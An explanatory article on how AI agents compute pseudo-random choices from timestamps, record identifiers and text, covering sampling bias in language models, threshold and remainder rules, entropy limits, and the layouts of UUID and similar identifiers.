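# Pseudo-randomness that AI agents derive from timestamps, identifiers and other context

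## Why an agent would take a random choice from its input

An AI agent is a language model that software has set up to take actions. The model reads a task, usually with records and tool results attached, and its answer determines what happens next. Some of these decisions should be random, such as which transactions go to a human for review. But a language model has no random number generator of its own, so an agent that needs a random number may compute one from its input, using a timestamp, a task number or a record identifier. The result is pseudo-random, which means that it looks random but comes from a fixed rule.

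Suppose a company runs four copies of one model, each in a separate run with no memory of the others and no contact with them. All four receive the same customer record, which has a long identifier beginning 4c19 at the top, and an instruction to act on the record with probability 1/3. Each copy could read the identifier as a number, find that it lies in the lowest third of the possible range, and act. Over many records, each copy would act about a third of the time. But on this record all four act together, and anyone who knew the rule and saw the identifier could have predicted it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, ran the fullest test of this situation so far, on six reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer). One version of the prompt told each agent to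 choose "with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the other agents". An agent's target rate, q, is the probability with which it should act.

### When a policy needs chance

A single agent facing a fixed problem gains nothing from choosing at random, because it can take its best option. Copies of an agent can gain from it, because they all follow the same policy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both drive to the same place. Any rule without randomness sends both taxis to the same place, for a payoff of 1. If each taxi independently drives to work with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when p is one half.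 The team would earn the full 2 if someone assigned the taxis different destinations.

According to *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023), when agents cannot answer the question "Am I agent 1 or agent 2?", it makes sense for them all to use the same strategy, and the designer then searches over probability distributions on actions.

Randomizing does not always help identical agents. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all play action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and nothing otherwise. Robots that played b with probability 1/10 and c with probability 9/10 would achieve the second combination only 39% of the time, so the best shared policy is for all of them to play a.

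Copies of an agent that share a policy can still behave differently, because the policy can respond to what each copy observes. For example, two taxis with the same policy but different number plates could split up by following a rule about plates. It is therefore reasonable for an agent to look for an identifier to base its choice on, provided that the identifiers differ between copies.

Random choices also protect against people who would profit from predicting them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) cites two examples from economics, random sales that keep rivals and shoppers from anticipating prices and random audits that deter evasion. An agent that picks 1% of transactions for human review is in the same position as the auditor. A private identifier is not enough to keep its picks unpredictable, because the sender of a transaction may be able to see or even choose the identifier.

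### Why sampling tokens does not deliver the stated odds

The difficulty is easy to miss because a language model already involves chance. The model builds up its text from small units called tokens, each of them a whole word or part of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software outside the model, called the sampler, picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. The sampler divides each token's score by the temperature T, so the token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely token more strongly, temperatures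 above 1 spread the choice out, and at 0 the sampler always picks the most likely token.

If a model gave the token for "act" a probability of 1/3 and the token for "wait" 2/3, the sampler would choose between them at those rates, with a separate draw for each copy. Trained models rarely spread probability across tokens this way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two numbers, the answer changed to B. Yet the same model correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

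Raising the temperature cannot close a gap of this kind. On some of these tasks, the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14, which at temperature 1 means odds of about 1.2 million to one. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a difference of 0.85, so the temperature would have to be near 17, but the provider's maximum was 2.

Newer models with reasoning switched on do no better. Foster had six of them choose between two options with stated probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100. When the probabilities were unequal, four of the six chose the likelier option every time, and a fifth, GPT-6 Luna, did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. An agent that chooses this way will almost never act when told to act with probability 1/3. Ezaki and colleagues saw the same behavior when their prompt asked for independent choices at 1/3 but contained no identifier. GPT-6 Sol acted in 3% of its answers and Gemini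 3.8 Flash in none.

Much of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after this stage, and in all 15 usable pairs the choice of "random" numbers became less even. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between requested and produced distributions at successive training stages of one open model, OLMo-2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. The models were already unreliable samplers before instruction training, which made them worse.

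Gu, De and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, report the broadest direct test in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. Besides the bias, they describe a structural problem. The sampler chooses tokens, but a policy is defined over actions, and tokens seldom correspond one to one with actions. For example, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token. A reasoning model's intermediate text may also determine the answer well before the sampler reaches the token that states it. To choose an action with probability 1/3, the model would have to assign that probability at whichever token determines the action.

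Gu and colleagues drew 1,024 answers for each of several target distributions and compared them with the target using a goodness-of-fit test. The test's p-value is the probability that a true random source would miss the target by at least as much. Across four models and three distributions (the digits 0 to 9, the interval from 0 to 1, and a bell curve), the largest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴². The answers still failed the test when the temperature or other sampler settings were changed. The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Given the list left, right, up, down, fire, the models tended to pick "up", but when "up" and "down" were moved to the front, they shifted to "left" and "right".

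With that many answers, a tiny p-value shows that a bias exists but not how much harm it does. A patrol game gives a better idea of the harm. The agent must choose one of four servers to inspect, and the prompt tells it to select each with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker cannot exploit it. The attacker strikes the server that the agent inspects least, and succeeds with probability 1 − min p, where min p is that server's share of the inspections. If the agent chooses uniformly, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls per model, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini-3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash, which each gave one server about one inspection in a thousand. These figures assume that the attacker has already learned the agent's habits. Against an attacker who chooses at random, any pattern of inspection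 blocks one attack in four.

### Seeds, and where an agent can find one

Reasoning models are much better at arithmetic than at picking random numbers, and ordinary computers get most of their random numbers from arithmetic. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a pseudo-random number generator as a deterministic process that takes one or more inputs, called seeds, and outputs values that appear random under specified statistical tests. A simple one multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The seed 7 always produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on, while the seed 2 produces 13, 4, 7, 6. Stronger generators, such as those in NIST's *Special Publication 800-90A*, use encryption routines or hash functions. A hash function turns any text into a number, always the same one for the same text, and usually gives similar texts unrelated numbers.

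In tests by Gu and colleagues, models were given a seed and the code of a simple generator, but could not run the code. Gemini-2.5-Pro worked out the correct digit in 94.3% of cases, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 97.5%. An agent can therefore do the calculation, but it lacks a seed.

An agent could make up its own seed, but the seed would then have the same kind of bias as a direct choice. When Gu and colleagues asked models to invent a seed, the models repeatedly produced the same few. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52%. Instructions to write a long random string and then transform it work better, but they only help an agent that has received them.

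An agent can also run code to make a random choice, but this does not always work. When Gu and colleagues let models write Python, the models called its standard random function without setting a seed. The results barely varied, probably because the environment started each run from the same fixed seed. Adding an instruction to seed the function, for example from the current time, fixed this for Gemini-3.0-Pro, but Gemini-2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

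The remaining source is the input, where a record identifier looks random, takes no extra work to obtain and differs from one record to the next. A seed that an agent takes from such material is called a context-derived seed, and it can work well if judged only by how often the agent acts. In a group task that never mentioned randomness, Ezaki and colleagues estimated that the models whose choices followed the size of the identifier would act at rates of 0.29 to 0.33 on random identifiers, against a target of 1/3.

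Text in the prompt can also sway a choice without any such calculation. In *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) had an open OpenAI model play a slot machine with reels numbered 1 to 10. Mentioning 10 as a lucky number raised the share of 10s in the results from 1.7% to 15.9% in one mode of play and from 8.8% to 15.3% in the other. Mentioning "10 o'clock" had no such effect.

### Two origins of variation

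An agent's choice can thus vary for two reasons, and the difference decides what happens when several copies face the same task. Write the choice as g(x, w), where x is the input and w stands for the sampler's random picks. Four copies that receive the same record share x, but each has its own w. Variation that comes from w can differ between them. Variation that comes from x cannot, however random the identifier looks, because there is only one identifier. (Server hardware adds a little noise of its own. Even at temperature 0 the services are not fully deterministic, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, and a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from it gives the main reason: the load on the server, and with it the number of requests processed together, keeps changing.)

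Repeating a prompt word for word separates the effect of the input x from that of the sampler noise w, since x stays fixed while w varies. Ezaki and colleagues ran each prompt twice for 64 identifiers, with a target of 1/3. For the four model settings whose choices followed the identifier's size, the two answers agreed in 78% to 92% of cases. Independent draws at the observed rates would have agreed in about 50%. Most of the apparent randomness therefore came from the identifier, and some came from sampler noise.

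### Calibration, independence and unpredictability

Whether this is a fault depends on what the policy requires, and "random" covers three separate requirements. One is calibration, which means that the agent acts at the target rate in the long run. Varied answers are not necessarily calibrated. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark of 448 sampling tasks. A model passes a task if a statistical test finds no clear difference between 100 of its answers and the true distribution, and no model passed more than 40% of the tasks.

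Independence means that one copy's choice carries no information about another's. If two copies each act with a probability of 1/3, both act one time in nine when their choices are independent, but one time in three when they always make the same choice. Unpredictability means that nobody can guess the choice in advance more accurately than the target probability alone allows. At a target of 1/3, that limit is two times in three, which anybody can reach by always guessing "will not act".

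Choices can have some of these three properties without the others. If each of the four copies rolls its own hidden die and acts on a 1 or a 2, the choices are calibrated, independent and unpredictable. If one hidden roll decides for all four, the choices are still calibrated and unpredictable, but no longer independent. If the copies act on every record whose number is divisible by three, the rate is still right, but they all make the same choice and anyone can predict it. If each copy rolls its own die in public, the choices are calibrated and independent, but predictable to anyone who sees the rolls.

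A context-derived seed puts the last property most at risk. NIST calls a process pseudo-random when its outcome is deterministic but effectively random "as long as the internal action of the process is hidden from observation". Whoever created the record can see its identifier, so only the rule that the agent applies to it can be hidden.

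## How models turn an identifier into a choice

An agent that bases a random choice on an identifier picks a field from its input, reads the field as a number, reduces that number to a small range, and maps the result to an action. To act a third of the time, for example, it could pick the field `agent_id`, read it as a very large whole number, divide it by 3, and act if the remainder is 0.

A model could turn an identifier into a choice in many ways, but the tests so far point to a few simple rules. Ezaki and colleagues note that Serrano and colleagues, earlier in 2026, had already seen models apply such rules in single responses without being told to use the identifiers. Ezaki and colleagues then tested six models for two specific rules.

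### The threshold rule and the remainder rule

Both rules start from an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. Hexadecimal is base 16, with the letters a to f standing for 10 to 15, so 32 digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1.

The threshold rule depends on the size of the number:

1. Read the identifier as a number N.
2. Divide N by 2¹²⁸. The result, called the value fraction, lies between 0 and 1.
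3. Act if the value fraction is below the target rate q.

The remainder rule depends on divisibility:

1. Read the identifier as a number N.
2. Divide N by 1/q (by 3 if the target is 1/3) and keep the remainder.
3. Act if the remainder is 0.

Both rules give the right rate on random identifiers, because a third of the range lies below 1/3 and every third whole number is divisible by 3. But they pick out different identifiers. At a target of 1/3, the rules give opposite answers on both of the examples in Ezaki and colleagues' prompts.

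| Identifier | Value fraction | Sum of digits | Threshold rule | Remainder rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b48244e12586475cb983e1449b9e438d | 0.71 | 222 | does not act | acts |
| 382e96e9-0f6d-4674-8c25-73370269b847 | 0.22 | 214 | acts | does not act |

The sum of the digits leaves the same remainder on division by 3 as the full 128-bit number. A digit d that stands k places from the right end contributes d × 16ᵏ to the number. Since 16 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so does every power of 16, and d × 16ᵏ therefore leaves the same remainder as d. The first sum, 222, is 3 × 74, and the second, 214, is 3 × 71 + 1. Schoolchildren use the same method with decimal numbers, which works because 10 also leaves remainder 1. The digit sum also works for a target of 1/5, because 15 is divisible by 5. Targets of 1/2 and 1/4 need only the last digit, because 16 is divisible by both 2 and 4.

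The threshold rule usually takes even less work. One third is 0.5555… in base 16, so an identifier that begins with a digit from 0 to 4 is below the threshold, and one that begins with 6 or more is above it. The model needs to check the second digit only if the first is 5. The remainder rule at 1/3, by contrast, requires all 32 digits.

The rules also behave differently when the target changes. The second identifier has a value fraction of 0.219, so under the threshold rule it triggers action at targets of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 but not at 1/5. Under this rule, any identifier that triggers action at one target also does so at every higher target. Under the remainder rule, an identifier can trigger action at 1/3 but not at 1/2, since a number can be divisible by 3 without being divisible by 2. The simple form of the remainder rule also works only when 1/q is a whole number.

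### Sums of character codes and rolling hashes

Many fields are not hexadecimal numbers, but a model can still convert them to numbers by using the codes that computers store for each character. In ASCII, for example, "0" is 48 and "A" is 65. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) studied what models do with such codes. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string and derive its choice from it. The model makes up this seed instead of finding it in its input, but the conversion works the same way. They had a second model classify 1,200 responses from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and two methods stood out.

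The simpler one adds up the character codes:

1. Look up the code of each character.
2. Add the codes.
3. Divide the sum by the number of options n, keep the remainder, and take the option with that number.

An illustration by Sakana AI, the company where both authors work, flips a coin with the string xK9mQ3p2. The codes add up to 655, which is odd, so the coin shows tails. (The illustration gives the sum as 735. That is also odd, so the slip happens not to matter.)

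The second method is a rolling hash, which updates a running value h one character at a time:

1. Start with h = 0 and choose a base B and a divisor n.
2. For each character in turn, compute h × B + code, divide by n, and make the remainder the new h.
3. Choose an option according to the final h.

In one printed example, DeepSeek-R1 had to answer "heads" with probability 0.3, and used B = 256 and n = 100. The string began with "8", whose code is 56, so h became 56. The next character was "s", with code 115, and 56 × 256 + 115 = 14,451, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 100. A model can use remainders for a probability such as 0.3 by comparing the final one with a threshold, which was 30 in this example. After 31 characters h was 29, so the answer was heads.

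A plain sum ignores the order of the characters, while a rolling hash usually changes when two characters swap places. DeepSeek-R1 mostly used plain sums when all options were equally likely. When the probabilities were unequal, it used rolling hashes more often, scaling the result to a fraction between 0 and 1 and comparing it with thresholds.

For hexadecimal identifiers, these methods are closer to the remainder rule than they look. Reading a hexadecimal number from left to right is a rolling hash with base 16. At a target of 1/3, the sum of character codes gives the same remainder as the sum of digits if the letters are lowercase, because the codes of 0 to 9 exceed the digits' values by 48 and those of a to f by 87, both of which are divisible by 3. For the two identifiers above, the codes add up to 2,070 and (without the hyphens) 1,984, which again leave remainders 0 and 1. An observer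 who sees only the choices cannot tell which of these calculations a model did.

### Which models followed which rule

The first of the seven studies by Ezaki and colleagues tested single agents. The prompt told each agent that it belonged to a group, that every member would either participate or not, and that the group should minimize the expected value of (f − q)², where f is the share of members who participate and q is the target rate. The agents could not communicate. The target rate appeared only in this formula, and the prompt did not ask for a random choice. Below the formula, the prompt included an irrelevant subject line about stationery and an `agent_id`. It ended by asking the agent to choose "based on the information available".

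Random identifiers are inefficient for telling the two rules apart. At a target of 1/3, both rules would give "no" for four ninths of them and "yes" for only one ninth. The researchers therefore selected 64 random identifiers so that each of the four combinations of yes and no occurred 16 times. The rules disagree on half of this set, so a model that follows one rule matches the other only at chance level.

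The experiment tested six models in ten settings, seven with reasoning and three without. In every setting, the model answered for all 64 identifiers at targets of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. In the seven settings with reasoning, it answered a second time at 1/3. A rule's effect is the participation rate on identifiers for which the rule gives a yes, minus the rate on those for which it gives a no, averaged over the four targets. The effect is 1 if a model always follows the rule and 0 if it ignores the rule.

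| Model and reasoning setting | Threshold effect | Remainder effect | Same answer twice at 1/3 | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, high | 0.80 | −0.06 | 92% | 126 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.70 | −0.09 | 91% | 2,255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.68 | −0.05 | 88% | 259 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.62 | 0.11 | 78% | 1,557 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 0.31 | 0.23 | 63% | 636 |
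| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 0.02 | 0.32 | 60% | 4,042 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maximum | 0.01 | 0.16 | 69% | 790 (with answer) |
| GPT-6 Sol, off | 0.02 | 0.07 | – | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, off | −0.03 | −0.05 | – | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0 |

The identifier influenced the choice in all seven reasoning settings. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the identifiers, effects as large as the real ones appeared at most once in a thousand shuffles. GPT-6 Sol and the two Gemini models used thresholds, GPT-5.4 mini used remainders, and GPT-6 Luna did some of both. Claude Sonnet 5's effects look very small in the table partly because they are averaged across targets. Its remainder effect was 0.50 at a target of 1/3, but it rarely participated at 1/4 and 1/5.

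With reasoning off, the models stopped basing their choices on the identifier. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to every identifier at a given target. GPT-6 Sol is the clearest case, with a threshold effect of 0.02 with reasoning off and 0.80 with it on, using the same prompts. The calculation seems to need only a few intermediate steps. GPT-6 Sol used a median of 126 tokens, and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the threshold rule about as closely at its low setting as at its high one, which used nearly nine times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 mini used by far the most tokens, which would be consistent with adding up 32 digits, but the token counts alone do not establish that it did this.

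Ezaki and colleagues had used an earlier exploratory screen of the models to predict a rule type for nine of the ten settings, and these results matched eight of the predictions. The exception was GPT-6 Luna, which they had expected to use remainders.

### Why the threshold rule failed at one half

A second set of predictions did fail. The researchers expected the threshold settings to show an effect of at least 0.4 at every target, but none of them did at a target of 1/2. GPT-6 Sol came closest with 0.33. Gemini 3.8 Flash had −0.10 at its low setting and −0.05 at its high one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.04. These figures pull down the averages in the table. Over the other three targets, the same four settings' averages range from about 0.81 to 0.96, so they followed the rule almost every time at those targets.

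When the target was 1/2, the models seem to have switched to using odd and even numbers. Of the reasoning summaries that came with the answers, 80% mentioned odd or even at a target of 1/2, compared with 12% at 1/3. But models in the threshold settings do not seem to have simply participated when the identifier was even, since that would have produced a clear remainder effect in those settings.

One possible explanation is that a target of 1/2 does not determine which identifiers should mean "participate". At 1/3 the smaller share of identifiers has to mean "participate", but at 1/2 the shares are equal, so a model could instead let even numbers stand for option A, whatever option A is. Option A meant participating in half of the prompts and not participating in the other half, so this habit would cancel out in both measured effects. Whatever the reason, a rule that describes a model very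 well at one target can fail at another, so predicting an agent's choices requires testing the rule at the target the agent will use.

### Agreement within and between models

The rule effects can fail to show that a model's choices depend on the identifier. For example, a model that acted whenever the remainder was 1 would have the right rate and depend completely on the identifier, but its remainder effect would be negative. Repeating the prompts also reveals this kind of dependence. Two independent answers that are each positive with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Here p was about one half, because each rule gives a yes for half of the designed identifiers, so the answers would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

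The four threshold settings were far above that level, but the other three repeated their choices in only 60% to 69% of cases. With 64 identifiers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so GPT-5.4 mini's 60% would not be convincing by itself. Its choices do lean towards numbers divisible by 3, but much of the variation comes from the sampler, calculation errors or changes of method between runs.

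Repeating a prompt repeats the subject line as well as the identifier, so agreement between the answers does not by itself show that the identifier is responsible. For the threshold settings, the effects do show that it is, because the subject lines carried no information about the size of the identifier.

Different models also agreed with each other. At targets from 1/5 to 1/3, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% for independent draws at the same rates. To agree so often, these models from two competing companies had to pick the same field, read it the same way, and treat the low end of the range as "participate", although the high end would have worked equally well. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which used different rules, agreed in only 60% of cases.

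These figures suggest that buying agents from several developers might not make them independent if the models happen to share a rule. However, Ezaki and colleagues made the comparison after the fact and did not test groups that mixed models.

### What reasoning summaries can and cannot show

For some models, the developers' interfaces return a short summary of the reasoning behind an answer. These summaries can suggest which rule to test for, and they can distinguish between calculations that lead to the same choices. At a target of 1/3, Claude Sonnet 5's choices could not show whether it divided the whole number by 3 or only the sum of its digits, because both leave the same remainder. But half of its 128 summaries at that target mentioned digit sums, and 64% mentioned remainders.

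The summaries are weak evidence beyond that. GPT-6 Sol returned one for only 314 of its 640 answers, and those may not be typical. The researchers requested none from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, so the only evidence about the main user of remainders is the pattern of its choices. They sorted the summaries by keyword, without having human readers check the results, and a keyword does not show what the model did with the idea. In a later study, GPT-6 Sol picked customer requests for review. Of the summaries it returned for ordinary identifiers, 66% mentioned hashing and 57% mentioned leading digits. A hash and a threshold on the leading digits would select different requests, and the model may have considered one and used the other.

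A more basic problem is that models do not always describe their own reasoning faithfully. Ezaki and colleagues therefore base their argument on the models' choices and present the two rules as descriptions of behaviour. A model whose answers match the threshold rule may be computing something else that gives the same answers.

### How reliably models do the arithmetic

A rule gives the intended odds only if the model can carry it out. Gu and colleagues tested the last step, mapping a number to an option, separately. They put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked for a draw from a given distribution. In one example, Qwen3-32B received 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. It placed the number in the fifth of seven equal intervals and answered with the fifth colour, purple. In another, the options were left, right, up and down, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.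 The model laid these end to end, so that "right" covered the stretch from 0.2 to 0.6, which contained the supplied number, 0.337. The threshold rule is the same method with two options.

Even small models can turn an identifier into a digit. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed a test for equal frequencies of the digits 0 to 9, and every version from 4 billion up passed. All four that passed had the same p-value, 0.23, which suggests that they made the same correct conversions. Drawing from a bell curve takes more than a multiplication, and the 4-billion version failed that test, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁶, while the versions from 8 billion up passed.

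Simulating a whole random number generator by hand is harder. The generator in these tests multiplies its current state by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹. From the seed 1,000, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly reached 1,856,145,921 and took the last digit, 1, as its answer. Model size again affected accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B found the right digit in 21.3% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 92.6%, close to the rates of the larger models.

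The resulting numbers passed the tests for an even spread almost too well, with several p-values at 1.00, probably because of the seeds. Gu and colleagues suggest seeding each draw with its position plus a constant, and this generator turns consecutive seeds into regularly spaced results. Such results can have the right frequencies and still follow an obvious pattern.

The simulation broke down when the generator had to run twice. The method used for the bell curve needs two random numbers, and the second run starts from the large state left by the first. In one example, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly computed the first state as 444,797,859, but then multiplied it by 1,103,515,245 and got 490,886,191,097,864,355 instead of 490,841,218,349,860,455. The error is less than one part in ten thousand, but the next step keeps only a remainder, which depends on the exact product, so the approximation was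 useless. Gemini-2.5-Pro got fewer than 5% of these bell-curve draws right.

The two identifier rules differ in the same way. With a threshold, a model can misread most of the digits and still correctly place a value fraction of 0.71 above 1/3, but a single misread digit can change a remainder. This could be one reason the threshold settings in the first study were so much more consistent than GPT-5.4 mini, though nobody has tested this.

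Long inputs raise the risk of a mistake. Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 to choose among nine options using strings of a set length, and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. That share was 45% with 8 characters, fell to 14% with 24, and rose to 26% when they asked for 128. A good conventional generator scores about 13%, because 100 draws never match the target exactly. Short strings did not vary enough, and Misaki and Akiba attribute the later rise to arithmetic errors.

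A model can avoid the long calculation by reading only part of the string, but its choice then depends entirely on that part. QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, began 947 of 1,000 supposedly random strings with the digit 7. In 50 of the responses, it chose heads or tails from the first character alone. Of these, 45 had a string that started with 7, and 43 of them came out as tails. The threshold rule is a similar shortcut because it rarely uses more than the first digit or two. In some identifier formats, the first digits encode the date.

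## How much variation timestamps, counters, identifiers and text contain

A rule that turns an input into a choice cannot add variation. In the test by Misaki and Akiba, for example, 94.7% of QwQ-32B's strings began with a 7, so a rule that reads only the first character gives the same answer at least 94.7% of the time.

The usual measure of this limit is min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely value. That probability is also the best chance of guessing the value in one try. A fair coin flip has a min-entropy of 1 bit, a random hexadecimal digit has 4 bits, and QwQ-32B's first character has 0.08 bits. Because a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input, a choice it derives from a set of digits never has more min-entropy than those digits.

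An agent with a target rate of 1/3 should decide not to act two times in three, which corresponds to 0.58 bits. A coin flip has more than that but is not enough, because a fixed rule based on one flip can only act never, half the time or always. With N equally likely inputs, a fixed rule can only produce rates that are multiples of 1/N. One random hexadecimal digit allows a rate of 5/16, or 31%, and two digits allow 85/256, or 33.2%. Rarer actions need more digits. A single hexadecimal digit cannot be used to pick 1% of transactions, because the lowest rate above zero that it allows is 6.25%.

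### Clock readings

The seconds on a clock have 60 possible values, or 5.9 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. Suppose an agent chooses among seven options by dividing the seconds by 7 and taking the remainder. Since 60 is 8 × 7 + 4, the remainders 0 to 3 each come from nine of the 60 values, and the remainders 4 to 6 each come from eight. The first four options therefore each have a probability of 9/60 (0.150) and the last three 8/60 (0.133), while an even choice would give each option 1/7 (0.143).

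Total variation distance expresses such errors as one number. It is half the sum of the gaps between the actual and the intended probabilities:

½ × (4 × |9/60 − 1/7| + 3 × |8/60 − 1/7|) = 1/35 ≈ 0.029

This is also the largest error in the probability of any group of outcomes. Here the agent picks one of the first four options with probability 0.600 instead of 0.571.

For N equally likely values and M options, the distance is r(M − r)/(NM), where r is the remainder when N is divided by M. It is zero if M divides N, so the seconds (N = 60) divide evenly among two, three, four, five or six options. The distance is at most M/(4N), and a finer clock lowers this limit. With the milliseconds within a second (N = 1,000), the distance for seven options falls to 0.0009.

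This assumes that every clock reading is equally likely. That is reasonable for a message that a customer sends at an arbitrary moment, but a scheduled job that always starts exactly on the hour reads 0 seconds and takes the first option every time. The min-entropy is 0, and the distance from an even choice is 6/7, or about 0.86. A start-up delay of up to two seconds would add variation only among the first three options.

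Using the full date and time does not solve the problem. Computers commonly store it as Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and on the hour this number is always a multiple of 3,600. Because 3,600 is divisible by 2, 3, 4 and 5, an hourly job that applied the remainder rule at a target of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 would act on every run. With seven options, the remainder moves on by 2 each hour, because 3,600 is 514 × 7 + 2. The job then goes through all seven options in the same order every seven hours, so the long-run rates are exactly right but the sequence never varies.

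### Code seeded from the clock

An agent that can run code could pass the clock reading to a good random number generator, but the generator is a fixed rule whose results depend on the seed. If the environment set the same hidden seed for each run, that would explain why unseeded Python code gave nearly constant results in the tests by Gu and colleagues. The interpreter kept no state between calls, so every call would have returned the first number of the same sequence. A fixed seed has a min-entropy of 0, no matter how good the generator is.

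Nearly simultaneous calls can favour certain numbers even when a model seeds the generator from the current time. Gu and colleagues do not explain why, but a coarse clock would be enough to cause this. If a program rounds the time to whole seconds, all copies that start within the same second get the same seed and produce the same number. If it rounds to milliseconds, there is a 55% chance that at least two of 40 copies started at random moments within one second share a seed.

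Seeds that are close together can also cause trouble if the generator is simple. The small generator described earlier, which multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16, turns the seeds 7, 8 and 9 into 6, 11 and 0. Each result is 5 more than the last, wrapping from 15 back to 0. Copies that started one clock tick apart would get different numbers, but anyone who saw one number could work out the others.

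### Which parts of an identifier are random

Many records carry a UUID (universally unique identifier), a 128-bit number that a program can create without using a central registry. It is usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups separated by hyphens. *RFC 9562*, the current standard by Davis, Peabody and Leach, defines eight versions, which differ in what the digits contain. The 13th digit is the version number. The 17th is always 8, 9, a or b because its first two bits are fixed.

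Version 4, or UUIDv4, fills the other 122 bits with random or pseudo-random data. Its first twelve digits are random, so the threshold rule acts at the right rate, but a rule that used another position might not. The 13th digit is always 4. The 17th is always 8 or higher, so a rule that acted when that digit was in the lowest third of the hexadecimal range would never act.

Davis and colleagues explain that random identifiers can slow a database down badly, because each new record goes to a random place in its index. Many companies therefore invented identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so that new records sort after old ones. Davis and colleagues studied 16 such formats before adding time-ordered versions to the standard.

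Ezaki and colleagues surveyed the identifiers that agents can see in common software. The main types differ in how much of the identifier is random.

| Identifier | Part that encodes time | Random part | Part that counts upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUIDv4 | none | 122 bits | none |
| UUIDv7 | first 48 bits | up to 74 bits | sometimes a counter after the time |
| ULID | first 48 bits | last 80 bits | in one variant, the last part |
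| Snowflake (Discord, X) | leading bits | none | final bits |
| MongoDB ObjectId | leading bits | middle bits | final bits |
| Ticket or issue number | none | none | the whole number |

UUIDv7 is the most important time-ordered format here because the standard recommends it over the older time-based versions where possible. The example in *UUIDv7 in 33 languages* is 0190163d-8694-739b-aea5-966c26f8ad91. The first twelve digits give the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, here shortly after 10:14 UTC on 14 June 2024. The rest is random except for the version digit and two fixed bits. Some programs replace part of the random data with a counter. Python 3.14, for instance, puts a 42-bit counter after the time and ends with 32 fresh random bits. The documentation for a Rust package, docs.rs' *uuid7 1.8.0*, shows a similar layout.

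A ULID, like a basic UUIDv7, consists of a timestamp and a random part, but it is written as 26 characters in base 32. The first ten characters contain the time. In one variant, when the program creates several identifiers within the same millisecond, it adds to the previous random part instead of drawing a new one.

The final digits are a good source of variation in a basic UUIDv7 but a poor one in a snowflake or an ObjectId, where they contain a counter. The older UUIDv1 counts steps of 100 nanoseconds since 15 October 1582 and puts the fastest-changing 32 bits of the count first. These bits cycle through all their values every 430 seconds. At a target of 1/3, the threshold rule would act on every UUIDv1 created in the first 143 seconds of each cycle and on none created in the remaining 286. The last twelve digits often contain the address of the machine's network card, which makes them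 the same in every UUIDv1 from that machine.

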